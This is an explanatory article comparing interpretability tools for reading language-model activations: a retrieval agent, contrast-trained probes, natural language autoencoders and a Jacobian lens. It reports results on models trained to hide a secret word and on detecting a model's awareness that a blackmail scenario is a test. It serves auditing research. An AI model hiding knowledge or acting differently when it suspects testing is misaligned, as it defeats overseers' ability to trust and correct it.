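In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) put activations into words without training anything. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text around each activation's token, and gave a language model tools to search them. The language model can examine the activation under study only through these tools.

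The agent retrieves the stored activations most similar to the one under study, reads their texts and proposes a theme. It then averages the relevant activations into a direction, removes that direction from the activation under study and searches again. If the theme no longer appears in the results, the agent accepts it and looks for the next one. For a passage about music, it found themes such as artists, charts and production credits. The database limits what the agent can find. The agent did poorly on summaries of American bills until the researchers added some legal documents, which required no retraining.

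When a user names a concept, the agent instead writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, computes a difference of means and scores each text by its highest reading. The table shows the AUROC on ten AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 9B. The activation oracle is a language model that earlier researchers fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

| Method | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
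| Retrieval agent | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

This result is mostly evidence about the difference-of-means method, since the agent's part was to write the sentences. It suggests that a language model can build a usable probe on request, but the comparison doesn't include a probe built from a larger, carefully checked set of texts.

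In tests on models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, a single search led to the word or a related one 73 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the oracle and 51 percent for sparse autoencoder features. Balasubramanian and Feizi didn't compare the agent with natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens. The agent's tools can't isolate a concept unless a single direction or a small set of directions captures it.

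### Cost, errors and checks

| Method | Setup | Each reading | Question needed | Typical error | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-trained probe | Contrasting texts and a quick calculation | One weighted sum | Before training | High score for a confound | Hard negatives |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two language models | About 500 tokens of text | None | Fluent false detail | Whether the claim recurs and fits the text |
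| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer | One matrix product, then token scores | None | Missing concept or unreadable list | Swapping or removing the direction |
| Retrieval agent | A database of activations | Several language-model calls | None, or when reading | Theme from misleading neighbours | Reading the retrieved texts |

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, so researchers have to choose which tokens to read. The lens needs much less compute. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, found that monitoring a small set of words adds almost no overhead while a model generates text. *Jacobian Lens*, a public collection, offers ready-made matrices for several models.

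The lens takes less compute than the natural language autoencoder and often agrees with it. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation", compared with a hundred unrelated words. The score separated positions that the autoencoder had flagged for test awareness from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. This figure measures agreement between the two methods, which could both be wrong.

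They also gave an auditing agent each tool in turn and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts but clearly worse on the other two. In the Russian case, it showed nothing specific to Russian before "vodka". The answers counted as correct came from the autoencoder study, which favours the autoencoder, so we can't tell from the disagreement which tool was right.

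### From a description to a tested claim

A contrast-trained probe could help settle that disagreement by testing the claim that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker before any clear clue appears. A researcher could run the test as follows.

1. Write down the claim before looking at more transcripts, since the ones that suggested it can't also confirm it.

2. Have a language model write English messages by Russian speakers and by speakers of other languages, with the same topics and equally fluent English. A short setup can state the writer's first language, as long as the recorded tokens come from the message.

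3. Add hard negatives, such as a native English speaker writing about vodka or a holiday in Moscow. Then run the usual controls, including a word-count classifier and random directions.

4. Apply the probe to new transcripts, at tokens before any Russian clue. Compare messages that led to Russian replies with similar messages that led to English ones and with messages that led to Spanish ones. A probe that scores the Spanish cases just as high detects foreignness in general.

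5. Remove the direction while the model reads the message and count the Russian replies. Compare the result with removing random directions.

If the probe finds nothing, the verbalizer's description may still be right, since the synthetic texts may not have captured how the model represents the concept in these conversations. But the description then has no other support, so the researcher shouldn't report it as a finding.

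A researcher can also find a direction first and then use these methods to interpret it. Multiplying the direction by $W_U J_\ell$ lists the words it promotes, and searching a database for similar activations shows the texts it resembles. Gurnee and colleagues examined a sparse autoencoder feature for which the most strongly activating passages looked like technical prose. The lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and when they suppressed the feature, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. If the lens listed "night" and "dark" for a fear direction, the researcher would know to rewrite the stories set at night or in the dark.
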